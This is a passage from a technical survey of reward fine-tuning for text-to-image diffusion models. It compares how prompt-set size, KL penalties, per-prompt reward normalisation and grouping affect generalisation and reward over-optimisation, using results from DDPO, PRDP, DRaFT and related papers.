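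Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, supply the comparison at equal reward that He and colleagues left out. They stopped each run when it first reached a given score and then measured variety and drift. Their method resembles a blend of anchor data and GARDO's bonus. In its simplest form, a picture earns extra reward for lying far from the model's other pictures for that prompt, and loses reward for lying far from a few pictures by the original model:

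$$r_{\text{extra}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p_\theta}\big[d(x,x')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{pre}}}\big[d(x,y)\big]$$

Eight reference pictures per prompt were enough for this reward to preserve more diversity than a KL penalty alone. At a GenEval score of 0.96, diversity was 0.196 with the reward and 0.174 with the penalty alone, and the reward's output had drifted less from the original model's. A version that only pushes pictures apart reached 0.225. Passaro and colleagues measured diversity with a network that none of their methods had trained on, so this is stronger evidence than GARDO's own score. The original model's diversity on the same prompts was 0.302, so even the best of these methods lost about a quarter of it.

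## Training on one prompt up to a few hundred

Anchor data and KL penalties limit the damage from reward fine-tuning without changing the prompts. The early online experiments are useful for studying the effect of the prompts themselves because they used very few, sometimes only one. The trained models improved on related prompts they had never seen, so a small prompt set does not necessarily lead to a large generalisation gap. But the models also over-optimised their rewards and produced less varied images, and there is little evidence that a few hundred more prompts would have prevented this.

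### One prompt per model

Fan and colleagues trained four copies of Stable Diffusion v1.5 with ImageReward as the reward, each on a single prompt: a green rabbit, a cat and a dog, four wolves in a park, or a dog on the moon. Each copy generated 20,000 pictures of its prompt during training. This set-up should be the most likely to overfit to its prompts.

Fan and colleagues then tried each model on a close variant of its prompt: a green cat, a cat and a cup, four birds in the park, a lion on the moon. On several of these, the pictures matched the prompt better than the original model's did. However, they showed only sample pictures, without scores, and each variant keeps most of the training prompt's wording. They did not report how training on 20,000 pictures of a dog on the moon affected the model's portraits or street scenes.

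Training on one prompt could also spoil the images for that prompt. Without a KL penalty, the green rabbits came out with over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes. Adding the penalty while training on the same prompt let the model score well on both ImageReward and a separate aesthetic predictor.

*VARD* (Dai, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) adds a similar penalty to a back-propagation method. A second network, called a value function, is trained to predict the average reward of the finished pictures that a partly denoised picture could become. The generator follows the gradient of that prediction at every denoising step, with a penalty on the squared distance between its next step and the original model's. Because both models add noise of the same variance, this is another form of the per-step KL penalty. Dai and colleagues argue that averaging over possible outcomes keeps a few extreme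 rewards from dominating. But the value function learns only from pictures for the training prompts, so it too could overfit if the prompt set is narrow.

### From one prompt to 183

Fan and colleagues also trained one model on 104 captions from MS-COCO and another on 183 prompts from DrawBench, a collection of difficult test prompts.

| Prompt set | ImageReward before | ImageReward after | Aesthetic score before | Aesthetic score after |
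|---|---|---|---|---|
| 104 MS-COCO prompts | 0.22 | 0.55 | 5.39 | 5.43 |
| 183 DrawBench prompts | 0.13 | 0.58 | 5.31 | 5.35 |

The reward rose substantially and the aesthetic score did not fall. These are averages over 30 pictures for each *training* prompt, so they give T, the reward on training prompts, but not the generalisation gap.

The runs on a hundred or more prompts avoided the damage seen with one, but each prompt also got much less training, so the number of prompts may not be the reason. The multi-prompt runs generated 50,000 pictures each, or about 480 per MS-COCO prompt and 270 per DrawBench prompt, compared with 20,000 for the green rabbit. Fan and colleagues also cut the KL weight to a tenth, sampled larger batches, and added a value function to make the gradient estimates less noisy. In a single-prompt test, the value function alone had raised the final ImageReward score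 for "A dog on the moon" from 0.86 to 1.51. The weaker KL penalty should have made damage more likely, so the absence of damage is mildly encouraging, but it is hard to conclude more with so many settings changed.

More prompts also made training harder. Fan and colleagues needed longer runs and more tuning for the multi-prompt models, and DDPO later failed on a set of 100,000 prompts.

*DiffExp* (2025) introduces a way to explore more varied images during training. It tests models trained on DrawBench prompts using 150 difficult, unseen prompts from another benchmark, Parti. The new method reached higher rewards than the baseline on the Parti prompts. This is a better test than replacing "dog" with "lion" in a prompt, because different people wrote the two prompt sets.

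### What carried over from 45 animals

The best-known evidence for transfer comes from DDPO, where the gain in aesthetic score from training on 45 animals carried over very well to 38 other animals and less well to 50 everyday objects. However, the choice of reward made this an easy test.

The aesthetic predictor scores images without using the prompt. It is a linear model on top of an image embedding, fitted to 176,000 human ratings, and the highest-rated pictures were mostly artworks. Black and colleagues found that training against it turned naturalistic animals into artistic drawings. The same change of style would presumably raise the scores of pictures of other subjects, such as toasters. A large generalisation gap would have required the model to make drawings only when the prompt named one of the 45 animals, which is probably harder to learn than making drawings of everything.

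T − U can therefore be small even when the pictures are bad. If the predictor scores drawings too highly, the model has learned to exploit that error in pictures of toasters as well, and U − V grows along with U. A user who wants a plain photograph of a chair might even see this transfer as a fault.

A reward that depends on the prompt makes a harder test. Black and colleagues combined the 45 animals with three activities (riding a bike, playing chess and washing dishes) to make 135 prompts. As with the turtle prompts, the reward was based on descriptions by the vision-language model LLaVA. The trained model could then draw a capybara washing dishes, a new animal, and a duck taking an exam, a new activity. This is more impressive than a change of style, but the evidence is again a selection of pictures. Black and colleagues plotted reward on unseen prompts only for the aesthetic model.

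Nearly all the pictures also became more like cartoons, a style the reward did not explicitly specify. Black and colleagues suggest that most pictures of animals doing human activities in the original training data may be cartoons, or that LLaVA may recognise simple cartoons more easily. If the second explanation is right, the style is a mild case of over-optimisation.

Training on several prompts may also have helped with the hardest ones. The original model never succeeded at "a dolphin riding a bike", and Black and colleagues argue that this prompt would have been unlikely to improve on its own, with no reward to learn from, so the model had to learn the activity from easier animals. They did not test this by training on the dolphin prompt alone. Their reward was also graded, so some failed pictures would have scored higher than others and given the model something to learn from. Still,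 if they are right, adding prompts can raise T as well as U.

Later researchers took models trained on the same 45 animals and tested them with prompts less similar to the training set. *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking* (2025) used 500 complex prompts and reports that its method improved the images for these prompts instead of overfitting to the simple ones. Models trained on the aesthetic scorer, ImageReward or PickScore usually also scored higher under the other reward models. This makes it less likely that they were only exploiting the reward model they were trained on, though the reward models could share flaws.

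The training method can matter as much as the prompts. *Towards Better Alignment* (2025) tested its own method against DDPO on 1,600 pictures for new prompts built from the training templates, and its models matched the prompts better. They may simply have learned the task better, since U and T can both rise without the gap between them shrinking.

### Over-optimisation with 4 and with 398 prompts

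Black and colleagues trained one model, without a KL penalty, on all four of the prompts Fan and colleagues had used separately. They used ImageReward as the reward and the aesthetic predictor as a check. Within 25,000 pictures, the aesthetic score began to drop for one of the prompts, "four wolves in the park". Black and colleagues describe the over-optimisation as neither severe nor unreasonably fast.

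The number of prompts cannot explain why only the wolves went wrong, since all four prompts trained the same weights. The reward model's accuracy might. Fan and colleagues compared ImageReward's choices with human judgements for several kinds of prompt:

| Kind of prompt | Pairs on which ImageReward agreed with people |
|---|---|
| Colour | 86% |
| Location | 80% |
| Composition | 80% |
| Counting | 74% |
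| Complex prompts from users | 65% |

Counting is the weakest of the four simple skills, which fits the trouble with the wolves, though that was only one prompt. The last row is more worrying for using a broader prompt set to prevent overfitting, because moving from templates to real users' prompts may move training to where the reward is least reliable. Some of the fall in accuracy comes from the test itself, because the pairs for simple prompts were built from good-or-bad labels and the complex ones came from ImageReward's own test set, where the differences between pictures may be subtler.

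Black and colleagues also used a much larger set of prompts, the names of all 398 animals in the image collection ImageNet, for two rewards based on file size. When they rewarded pictures that compress badly, the model eventually stopped drawing animals and produced high-frequency noise. Noise makes a large file whatever the prompt, so it would still earn the highest reward with a thousand times as many prompts.

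They had no general way to prevent such failures, so for their sample pictures they chose by hand the last saved version of each model before it began to deteriorate. The samples therefore show what DDPO can do when someone stops training before the model deteriorates.

Loss of variety is harder to spot from reward curves. *Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) trained DPOK on the 45 animals for aesthetic score and found that its pictures converged on similar styles. The paper bases this comparison on sample pictures and promotes a rival approach that rewrites the prompts. But *Towards Better Alignment* measured diversity for DDPO, DPOK, DPO and a plain policy gradient, and found that all four reduced it. Neither paper varied the number of prompts, so we can't tell how much of the loss comes from training on few prompts.

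### Fewer prompts with a wider range

Sheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF*, come closer to separating size from diversity. They trained Stable Diffusion v1.5 with DDPO and ImageReward on two prompt sets. One contained the 398 ImageNet animal labels, often with synonyms or scientific names. The other contained 300 detailed descriptions of animals, vehicles, furniture and landscapes, such as a macaque in a hot spring with snow falling around it. The more detailed set was about a quarter smaller, so any advantage it had could not come from having more prompts.

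Sheng and colleagues were mainly interested in how much reward is lost when a model trained with random sampling is switched to deterministic sampling. DDPO needs random noise at each denoising step during training, but developers usually prefer deterministic sampling once the model is in use. The table gives the average ImageReward score under each kind of sampling, and the differences are calculated from those averages.

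| Training steps | Animals: random | Animals: deterministic | Difference | Rich prompts: random | Rich prompts: deterministic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| 200 | 1.03 | 0.92 | 0.11 | 1.17 | 1.09 | 0.08 |

The gap between the two samplers was already smaller for the rich prompts before training, and it shrank by about a third in both runs. Sheng and colleagues conclude that richer prompts reduce the gap, but the difference seems to come more from the prompts themselves than from training on them.

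With deterministic sampling, the rich prompts also produced a larger gain in reward, 0.74 against 0.54. But their scores varied more before training, with a standard deviation of 1.03 against 0.81. Divided by these standard deviations, the gains are nearly the same, at 0.72 and 0.67. A wider spread gives a policy-gradient method larger differences in reward to learn from, so this could be a real advantage of varied prompts, but for learning speed rather than for preventing overfitting.

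The two runs also seem to have been scored on different prompts, since the untrained model has a different average in each. Measuring a generalisation gap would require testing the model trained on animal labels on the furniture and landscape prompts, and the other model on the animal labels. The comparison also lasted only 200 steps, which may be too few to show whether richer prompts delay reward collapse. In a separate run on PickScore, Sheng and colleagues trained until the reward collapsed at step 1,476.

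### A sweep of prompt-set size

*Lens* (2026) directly tests the effect of the number of prompts on Microsoft's 3.8-billion-parameter image generator of the same name. The paper argues that the prompts for reward fine-tuning should cover the same range of subjects as the original training data. Microsoft's developers listed 8,406 items under ten headings, including people, food, fictional worlds and graphic design. A language model then wrote one prompt for each item, adding details such as colour, number or position.

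The reward came from another language model that can read images. It graded each picture against ten criteria written for its prompt, plus a general one for coherence and physical plausibility. At every step the generator drew 24 pictures for each of 48 prompts, and DiffusionNFT, an online method, updated it using the grades. The developers trained on the full set, half of it and a quarter of it in separate runs, each starting from the same model and stopping after 180 steps. The middle columns below are calculated from these settings.

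| Prompts | Average uses of each prompt | Pictures per prompt | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2,100 | 4.1 | 99 | 0.916 |
| About 4,200 | 2.1 | 49 | 0.920 |
| 8,406 | 1.0 | 25 | 0.930 |

With the same total training compute, more prompts gave a better score. This is a cleaner comparison than going from one prompt to 183, where the settings also changed. But quadrupling the prompts gained only 1.4 points, and the developers report one run of each size. GenEval has 553 prompts, and with the usual four images for each, chance alone would shift a score by about half a point, so the gain from using half the prompts instead of a quarter could easily be noise.

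The Lens paper describes the smaller sets as less diverse. But if they were drawn at random, even the quarter-size set probably covered all ten headings, with fewer items under each. In that case, the sweep mostly tests the effects of size and repetition, and it suggests that 2,100 well-spread prompts provide most of the benefit.

GenEval uses its own prompts and checks pictures with an object detector, not with the grader used in training. A higher score could therefore reflect a smaller generalisation gap, less exploitation of the grader, or both. Training reward for the three runs would help to separate these explanations, but the developers do not report it. GenEval's short prompts about simple objects also cover only a small part of what the 8,406 prompts were meant to protect.

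In a second experiment, which changed the range of prompts more clearly, the developers removed every prompt that involved writing and trained again for 180 steps. The average score on a benchmark of pictures with several pieces of text was 0.832, compared with 0.869 for the full set, and the text score on another benchmark was 0.946, compared with 0.960. Training on other subjects therefore did not fully substitute for training on text. The comparison does not include the model before fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether training without text prompts made the lettering worse or only improved it less.

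## Scaling from 45 prompts to 100,000

Black and colleagues trained on at most 398 prompts, and Lens was trained on 8,406. *PRDP* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used more than 100,000, from the training set of the Human Preference Dataset v2 (HPDv2). At that scale, DDPO, which had worked on 45 prompts, finished below the original model. The paper's own method, also called PRDP, raised the reward on unseen prompts by nearly as much as on training prompts. These results are limited evidence that a broad prompt set prevents overfitting, because the run gave the model little chance to overfit to any one prompt. DDPO probably failed because it could no longer separate rewards that were high because the image was good from rewards that were high because the prompt was easy.

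### Predicting differences in reward

PRDP is short for proximal reward difference prediction. It has the same KL-penalised objective as DPOK and, like DPOK, works with the whole denoising path $\bar{x}$ instead of the finished picture alone. For the best possible model $p^*$, the log-ratio between its probability for a path and the original model's is

$$\log \frac{p^*(\bar{x} \mid c)}{p_{\text{pre}}(\bar{x} \mid c)} = \frac{r(x,c)}{\beta} - \log Z(c)$$

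PRDP removes the normalising constant $Z(c)$ as DPO does, by taking two pictures, $a$ and $b$, for one prompt and subtracting one log-ratio from the other. Writing $\ell_\theta$ for the log-ratio of the model in training, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\ell_\theta(\bar{x}_a) - \ell_\theta(\bar{x}_b) - \frac{r(x_a,c) - r(x_b,c)}{\beta}\Big)^2\right]$$

DPO trains only on which of the two pictures won, whereas PRDP also uses the difference between their scores, which makes its training a regression. Suppose the two pictures score 0.30 and 0.27 and $\beta$ is 0.1. The target is the score difference divided by $\beta$, or 0.3. If training has so far raised the first picture's log-ratio to 0.1 and left the second at zero, the difference in log-ratios is 0.1 and the loss is $(0.3 - 0.1)^2 = 0.04$. Further training favours the first picture until that difference reaches 0.3. Deng and colleagues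 prove that the loss is zero for all pairs only when the model is the optimum of the KL-penalised objective.

In practice PRDP generates 8 or 16 pictures per prompt and uses every pair among them, which makes 28 or 120 pairs.

The plain regression was unstable even on 45 prompts. The pictures soon turned into noise, probably because the updates were too large. PRDP therefore saves a snapshot of the model at the start of each epoch and generates that epoch's pictures from it. At each denoising step, it clips the log-ratio to within a small distance of the snapshot's value. It computes the loss with and without clipping and uses the larger value. Once the model has moved more than that distance towards the target, moving further no longer lowers the loss. The idea comes from PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and DDPO clips its updates similarly.

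Generating new pictures in every epoch also mattered. On the 45 prompts, Deng and colleagues compared this online training with offline training on 51,200 stored pictures from the original model, using the same numbers of updates and reward scores. Online training matched the offline run's final reward after about 10 epochs, or roughly 5,000 pictures, and kept improving.

### The small run and the large run

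Deng and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 at two scales, with HPSv2 as the reward in some runs and PickScore in others. The smaller-scale runs used prompts of the form "A painting of a cat", with the same 45 animals as DDPO's original experiments. Some of the figures below are calculated from their settings.

| | Small run | Large run |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts in the set | 45 | over 100,000 |
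| Epochs | 100 | 1,000 |
| Pictures per epoch | 512 (32 prompts × 16) | 512 (64 prompts × 8) |
| Pictures in total | 51,200 | 512,000 |
| Average pictures per prompt | about 1,140 | about 5 |
| Updates to the weights | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The run with the larger prompt set used ten times as many pictures in total but less than a hundredth as many per prompt. It also had a slightly lower learning rate, a tenth of the KL weight and a wider clipping range.

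Both methods raised the model's scores on the 45 training prompts. DDPO raised the HPSv2 score from 0.2855 to 0.3398, and PRDP raised it to 0.3471. PickScore rose from 0.2179 to 0.2664 with DDPO and to 0.2700 with PRDP.

The next table gives the HPSv2 results for the large run. The gain is PRDP's improvement over the original model, and the gap is the gain on training prompts minus the gain on that row's unseen set.

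| Prompts | Original | DDPO | PRDP | PRDP's gain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPDv2 training set | 0.2685 | 0.2464 | 0.3175 | 0.0490 | – |
| Pick-a-Pic test set | 0.2665 | 0.2501 | 0.3050 | 0.0385 | 0.0105 |
| HPDv2 animation | 0.2737 | 0.2673 | 0.3223 | 0.0486 | 0.0004 |
| HPDv2 concept art | 0.2656 | 0.2558 | 0.3175 | 0.0519 | −0.0029 |
| HPDv2 painting | 0.2654 | 0.2570 | 0.3172 | 0.0518 | −0.0028 |
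| HPDv2 photo | 0.2750 | 0.2093 | 0.3159 | 0.0409 | 0.0081 |

DDPO scored below the original model on every set, with the largest drop on photo prompts. Many of its pictures had nothing to do with the prompt, and some were noise. With PickScore as the reward, its score fell on four of the six sets and rose slightly on concept art and painting. DDPO's score also fell on the training set, so its poor results came from failing to learn the task, not from a generalisation gap.

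### How small PRDP's gap is

PRDP gained an average of 0.0463 on the five unseen sets, 95% of its gain on training prompts. The PickScore run also averaged 95%, but varied more between sets, from 65% on photo prompts to 117% on paintings.

Only the Pick-a-Pic prompts come from a different collection, and there PRDP kept 79% of its training gain under both reward models. Unfamiliarity may explain only part of the shortfall, because Pick-a-Pic prompts seem harder to improve whichever set the model trains on. When Deng and colleagues trained PRDP on Pick-a-Pic prompts, with a weighted sum of PickScore, HPSv2 and an aesthetic score as the reward, the gain on Pick-a-Pic test prompts was still only 87% of the gain on animation prompts. In the two runs trained on HPDv2, the same ratio was 79% and 77%. Training on Pick-a-Pic prompts therefore makes up perhaps half the difference, but this is a rough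 estimate because the rewards differed between the runs.

Not all of the HPDv2 training prompts labelled "seen" were used in training, either. The large run drew 64 prompts in each of 1,000 epochs, or 64,000 draws from a set of over 100,000. Because the draws were random and independent, only about 47% of the prompts would be expected to come up at least once. Deng and colleagues measured the training score on 500 prompts picked at random from the whole set, so the model had probably never trained on about half of them. If the model did better on prompts it had trained on, this comparison would show less than half the difference.

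Even the prompts that were used mostly appeared only once or twice, with eight images each time. With so little repetition, the gap should be close to zero almost regardless of what the prompts were about. This benefit of a large prompt set comes from its size rather than its diversity.

Deng and colleagues did not measure how large the gap is with few prompts, because they did not test the model trained on 45 animals on the five unseen sets. We therefore can't tell from their results how much of the transfer came from using more prompts.

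The scores also don't measure the pictures' true quality. In the large runs, Deng and colleagues scored each model only with the reward model they had trained it on, and used no human raters. The sample pictures look clearly better than the original model's, but these results can measure only the gap T − U.

### Why DDPO became unstable

Black and colleagues normalised DDPO's rewards using a running mean and standard deviation for each prompt. With 45 prompts and 512 pictures per epoch, each prompt gets about 11 new pictures every time, so these statistics are accurate and up to date.

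In the large run, DDPO drew 512 prompts per epoch and generated one picture for each. Over 1,000 epochs, it made 512,000 draws from about 100,000 prompts, so each prompt came up about five times. Five rewards are too few to estimate a prompt's average reward well. They were also about 200 epochs apart, so the earlier ones came from a model that had since changed. According to the supplement to *PRDP*, DDPO could rarely use per-prompt normalisation under these conditions and used the average reward of all 512 pictures instead.

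A reward $r$ minus the batch average $m$ splits into two parts, where $m_c$ is the average for prompt $c$:

$$r - m = (r - m_c) + (m_c - m)$$

One part of a picture's reward measures how good the picture is for its prompt. The other part measures how high the prompt tends to score, which is no help in learning how to draw. Over very many pictures for the same prompt, this second part has no effect on the update, because raising the probability of all of them equally changes nothing. With only one picture per prompt, it does affect the update.

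Suppose pictures of a cat score 0.30 on average, pictures of a crowded market score 0.24, and the batch average is 0.27. A poor cat picture at 0.29 is then 0.02 above the batch average, and a good market picture at 0.25 is 0.02 below it. DDPO therefore makes the poor cat picture more likely and the good market picture less likely. Subtracting each prompt's own average would give −0.01 and +0.01, which have the correct signs. Reward models make this problem worse because the general level of their scores for each prompt is partly arbitrary. A more varied prompt set will usually have more variation in $m_c$, and so more of this noise.

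Deng and colleagues tested their diagnosis, which they call a conjecture, by running DDPO without per-prompt normalisation on the 45 animal prompts. It became unstable there too. Since the number of prompts was the same, removing the normalisation is enough to cause instability. The test does not show that restoring it would stabilise DDPO on 100,000 prompts.

### Drawing a group of pictures per prompt

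Generating several pictures for a prompt at once gives its average reward without waiting for the prompt to come up again. PRDP generates eight per prompt. They all come from the current model, so the average is never out of date.

PRDP has no explicit step that subtracts an average, but its comparison of pairs does the same job. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the log-probability of picture $i$, and $\bar{r}$ the average reward of the $B$ pictures for the prompt. Then

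$$\sum_{i<j} (r_i - r_j)(g_i - g_j) = B \sum_i (r_i - \bar{r})\, g_i$$

Up to a constant, the left side is the direction in which PRDP changes the weights while its log-ratios are still far from their targets. The right side is an ordinary policy gradient with the group's average subtracted. The log-ratios probably stayed far from their targets throughout these runs. With the $\beta$ of the small run, a reward difference of 0.01 gives a target of about 330, while clipping limited the movement at each denoising step to about a millionth per epoch. The large run used an even smaller $\beta$, which put its targets farther away.

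Deng and colleagues conclude that large-scale stability requires both their objective and clipping, since DDPO was unstable at that scale even with clipping. But their comparison changed both the objective and the number of pictures per prompt. PRDP had 64 prompts with eight pictures each, while DDPO had 512 prompts with one each. The algebra suggests that this grouping accounts for most of the difference in stability.

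Later work supports this. In *Dual-Grained Policy Optimization for Hallucination Reduction in Flow-Based RL* (2026), Tan, Liu and colleagues kept DDPO's objective but grouped images by prompt, and they report that training became much more stable. They used HPDv2 prompts and a newer generator, FLUX.1 dev. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO also group images by prompt, and usually divide rewards by the group's spread. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) subtracts the group's average reward but divides by the spread of the whole batch.

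However, a correct average doesn't guarantee good results. In *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025) used DDPO to train Stable Diffusion v2 on GenAI-Bench, a set of 1,600 prompts. The reward was VQAScore, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt. The score on those prompts fell from 66.9 to 65.7 out of 100. They added a KL penalty and a per-prompt baseline, but found no significant improvement over the original model. A much simpler method, which trains on the best 10 of every 100 pictures, reached 70.5. Anil and colleagues were promoting a refinement of that simpler method, but they tried several settings for DDPO and gave it more pictures and computation.

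Larger groups also leave room for fewer prompts. With 512 pictures per epoch, groups of 8 allow 64 prompts, while groups of 32 allow only 16. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) compared groups of 8, 16, 32 and 64 on a counting task, with five random seeds each. Larger groups made training steadier and gave better final results, but the paper settled on 32 to limit computation. It did not test the choice that developers with a limited budget face, between more prompts and larger groups for the same total number of pictures.

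### Fixing the prompts and varying the penalty

In another test, Deng and colleagues kept the prompts the same, training on the 45 plain animal names for 250 epochs with the LAION aesthetic predictor as the reward. They checked the results with HPSv2 and PickScore, which, unlike the aesthetic predictor, take the prompt into account.

| Model | Aesthetic score (reward) | HPSv2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
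| Original | 5.49 | 0.2836 | 0.2155 |
| DDPO, no KL penalty | 9.52 | 0.2629 | 0.1989 |
| PRDP, β = 0.1 | 9.70 | 0.2647 | 0.2038 |
| PRDP, β = 1 | 8.62 | 0.2794 | 0.2199 |
| PRDP, β = 10 | 7.45 | 0.2841 | 0.2212 |

DDPO reached an aesthetic score of 9.52 by generating much the same picture for a cat, a butterfly and a frog, regardless of the prompt. PRDP with a light penalty did the same and scored slightly higher. With the heaviest penalty, PRDP's aesthetic score rose about half as much as DDPO's, but its pictures still showed the right animals, and both check scores were at or above the original model's. Every row used the same number and variety of prompts, so the heavier penalty alone explains the difference between the three PRDP models.

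The model with the heaviest penalty had also optimised less. Deng and colleagues did not stop DDPO at an aesthetic score of 7.45 to see whether its animals were still recognisable. Black and colleagues cite earlier research on over-optimisation suggesting that a KL penalty may do no more than early stopping, and these results can't rule that out.

Whichever explanation is right, more prompts would probably not have helped here. The aesthetic predictor ignores the prompt, so a model can get the highest reward on any prompt set by always drawing the predictor's top-scoring picture. The prompt enters the formula for the best distribution, $p_{\text{pre}}(x \mid c)\, e^{\,r(x)/\beta}$, only through the original model, whose influence shrinks as $\beta$ gets smaller. This argument is inferred from the form of the reward, because Deng and colleagues did not run the aesthetic reward on the large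 prompt set.

The KL penalty gave the large HPSv2 run very little protection. A one-point difference in aesthetic score gives a regression target of 0.1 at $\beta = 10$ and 10 at $\beta = 0.1$, and the penalty at $\beta = 0.1$ was already too weak to keep the animals distinct. In the large run, a difference of 0.01 in HPSv2 score gave a target of over 3,000. If the images from that run stayed faithful to their prompts, the main reason must have been that HPSv2 takes the prompt into account or that training stopped early enough.

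Tan and colleagues found over-optimisation even with broad prompts and stable training. They trained FLUX.1 dev on HPDv2 prompts with DanceGRPO, using groups of 12 pictures, and stopped when the training reward began to fall on validation prompts. The HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.312 to 0.353, and ImageReward rose a little. But the CLIP score, a measure of how well a picture matches its prompt, fell from 0.388 to 0.361, and the score from a general-purpose reward model fell from 3.52 to 3.38. Tan and colleagues also describe over-sharpened pictures full of irrelevant detail.

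Tan and colleagues trace part of the problem to a lack of variety within each group. DanceGRPO starts all the pictures for a prompt from the same noise, so they share a layout and differ mainly in small details, and comparing them teaches the model little beyond those details. Tan and colleagues gave the pictures in some groups different starting noise and added a loss that keeps the model's predictions consistent from one denoising step to the next. With the same prompts and the same reward, the HPSv2.1 score reached 0.348 and the CLIP score was 0.384, which is almost as high as the original model's CLIP score.

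## Training on 1.5 million user prompts

In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) from Pinterest and MIT fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v2 on 1.5 million prompts from real users. Deng and colleagues had used about a fifteenth as many for PRDP, which dates from about the same time. Zhang and colleagues trained their own policy-gradient method and four older methods on the same prompts, with ImageReward as the reward. The policy-gradient method won the human comparison, but one of the older methods diverged and two made over-detailed, noisy pictures, so a very broad prompt set did not prevent over-optimisation. Even with the winning method, artefacts came back when Zhang and colleagues removed the anchor data.

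### The training method

The method is a modified DDPO. In each iteration the model generates 2,048 pictures in 50 denoising steps, and ImageReward scores them. The program then picks five of the denoising steps at random and makes one update for each, using the whole batch. The objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \min\big(w_t\,\hat{A},\; \mathrm{clip}(w_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big)\Big], \qquad w_t = \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\text{old}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}$$

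Here $p_{\text{old}}$ is the model that generated the pictures, and $\hat{A}$ is the picture's advantage, meaning its reward after normalisation. The clipping works much as it does in PRDP. Zhang and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.0001, which corresponds to a 0.01% change in a step's probability. This limits how far the model moves in one iteration, but the changes can still add up over a thousand iterations.

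Zhang and colleagues considered DDPO's per-prompt normalisation impractical for a prompt set with no fixed size, and used the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of the whole batch:

$$\hat{A} = \frac{r(x_0,c)-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\delta}}$$

where $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

After the reward updates, each iteration also takes a step on the ordinary denoising loss. The anchor data for this step are 12 million captioned images from LAION-5B that received high scores from an automatic aesthetic predictor.

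### How often each prompt came up

The average reward levelled off after about 1,000 iterations, or 2.05 million pictures. If a prompt was drawn separately for each picture, each prompt came up about 1.4 times on average. But Zhang and colleagues may have used 128 prompts per iteration and generated 16 pictures for each, as they did in a separate experiment on skin tone. In that case the run used at most 128,000 prompts, less than 9% of the set, and the other 1.4 million made no difference to the result.

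Either way, training rarely repeated a prompt, so T and U should be nearly equal for prompts of this kind, as in PRDP's large run. DRaFT repeated prompts at a similar rate, processing 384 pictures per step for about 4,000 steps, or 1.5 million in total. Differences between the two methods are therefore unlikely to come from prompt repetition.

### Five methods on the same prompts

Zhang and colleagues reimplemented the four older methods and trained them until their rewards levelled off, apart from RAFT, which diverged. They tested all five methods on 2,000 held-out prompts from DiffusionDB, the log of user prompts that also supplied the training set, and on PartiPrompts, the Parti benchmark's set of over 1,600 difficult prompts. The table gives ImageReward scores, from which the gains over the original model and the last ratio are calculated.

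| Method | DiffusionDB | Gain | PartiPrompts | Gain | PartiPrompts gain ÷ DiffusionDB gain | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.170 | – | 0.414 | – | – | – |
| ReFL | 1.290 | 1.120 | 0.832 | 0.418 | 37% | 4 |
| Policy gradient | 0.845 | 0.675 | 0.731 | 0.317 | 47% | 1 |
| DRaFT | 0.818 | 0.648 | 0.632 | 0.218 | 34% | 3 |
| Reward-weighted | 0.438 | 0.268 | 0.624 | 0.210 | 78% | 2 |
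| RAFT | 0.338 | 0.168 | 0.504 | 0.090 | 54% | 5 |

ReFL had by far the highest reward on both sets, but human raters put it fourth. Its pictures were full of fine detail and high-frequency noise. All these test prompts were unseen, so this is over-optimisation, not a generalisation gap, because U rose a long way without a matching rise in V. The raters' instructions were based on those for ImageReward's annotators, so different instructions are unlikely to explain why the human ranking differed from the reward.

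The human comparison covered 400 prompts, with five raters for each pair of pictures. Raters preferred the policy-gradient model to the original 80.3% of the time. They compared each older method only with the policy-gradient model, so the other four can be ranked only indirectly.

Every method gained less on PartiPrompts than on DiffusionDB, and some of this shortfall is probably a real generalisation gap. The gains are hard to compare directly because the two prompt sets have different score ranges. The original model starts at 0.170 on one and 0.414 on the other, so a gain of 0.1 may not mean the same improvement on both. As a rough check, untuned Stable Diffusion v2 scores 0.088 higher than untuned v1.5 on DiffusionDB and 0.158 higher on PartiPrompts. This suggests that scores on PartiPrompts are not especially hard to raise, though one pair of models is thin evidence. ImageReward's training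 images also came from DiffusionDB prompts, so PartiPrompts differ more from the training data of both the reward model and the generator.

Comparing the methods with one another is safer, because they all used the same two sets. The share of the gain that carried over ranges from 34% for DRaFT to 78% for reward weighting. But reward weighting had a much smaller initial gain, so its high share may only mean that the model changed little.

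RAFT failed for a different reason from ReFL. It keeps the best one in 24 of its latest pictures and trains on those. Zhang and colleagues argue that this limits it to the variety of its own recent output and makes it prone to overfitting. Variety lost in one round is missing from the pictures available in the next, and new prompts don't restore it. Reward weighting also trains on generated pictures, but here they always came from the original model, and raters ranked the method second.

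The aesthetic predictor would not have revealed RAFT's problem. It scored RAFT's pictures second-highest on both prompt sets, behind only the policy gradient's.

### Whether the reward's gradients are to blame

Zhang and colleagues suggest that ReFL and DRaFT are more prone to reward hacking because they have "direct access to the gradients of the reward model". The idea is plausible, but it needs some care, because policy gradients and back-propagation can estimate the same quantity. Suppose a denoising step adds Gaussian noise $\sigma\varepsilon$ to a mean $\mu$, and $r$ is the reward of the result. Then

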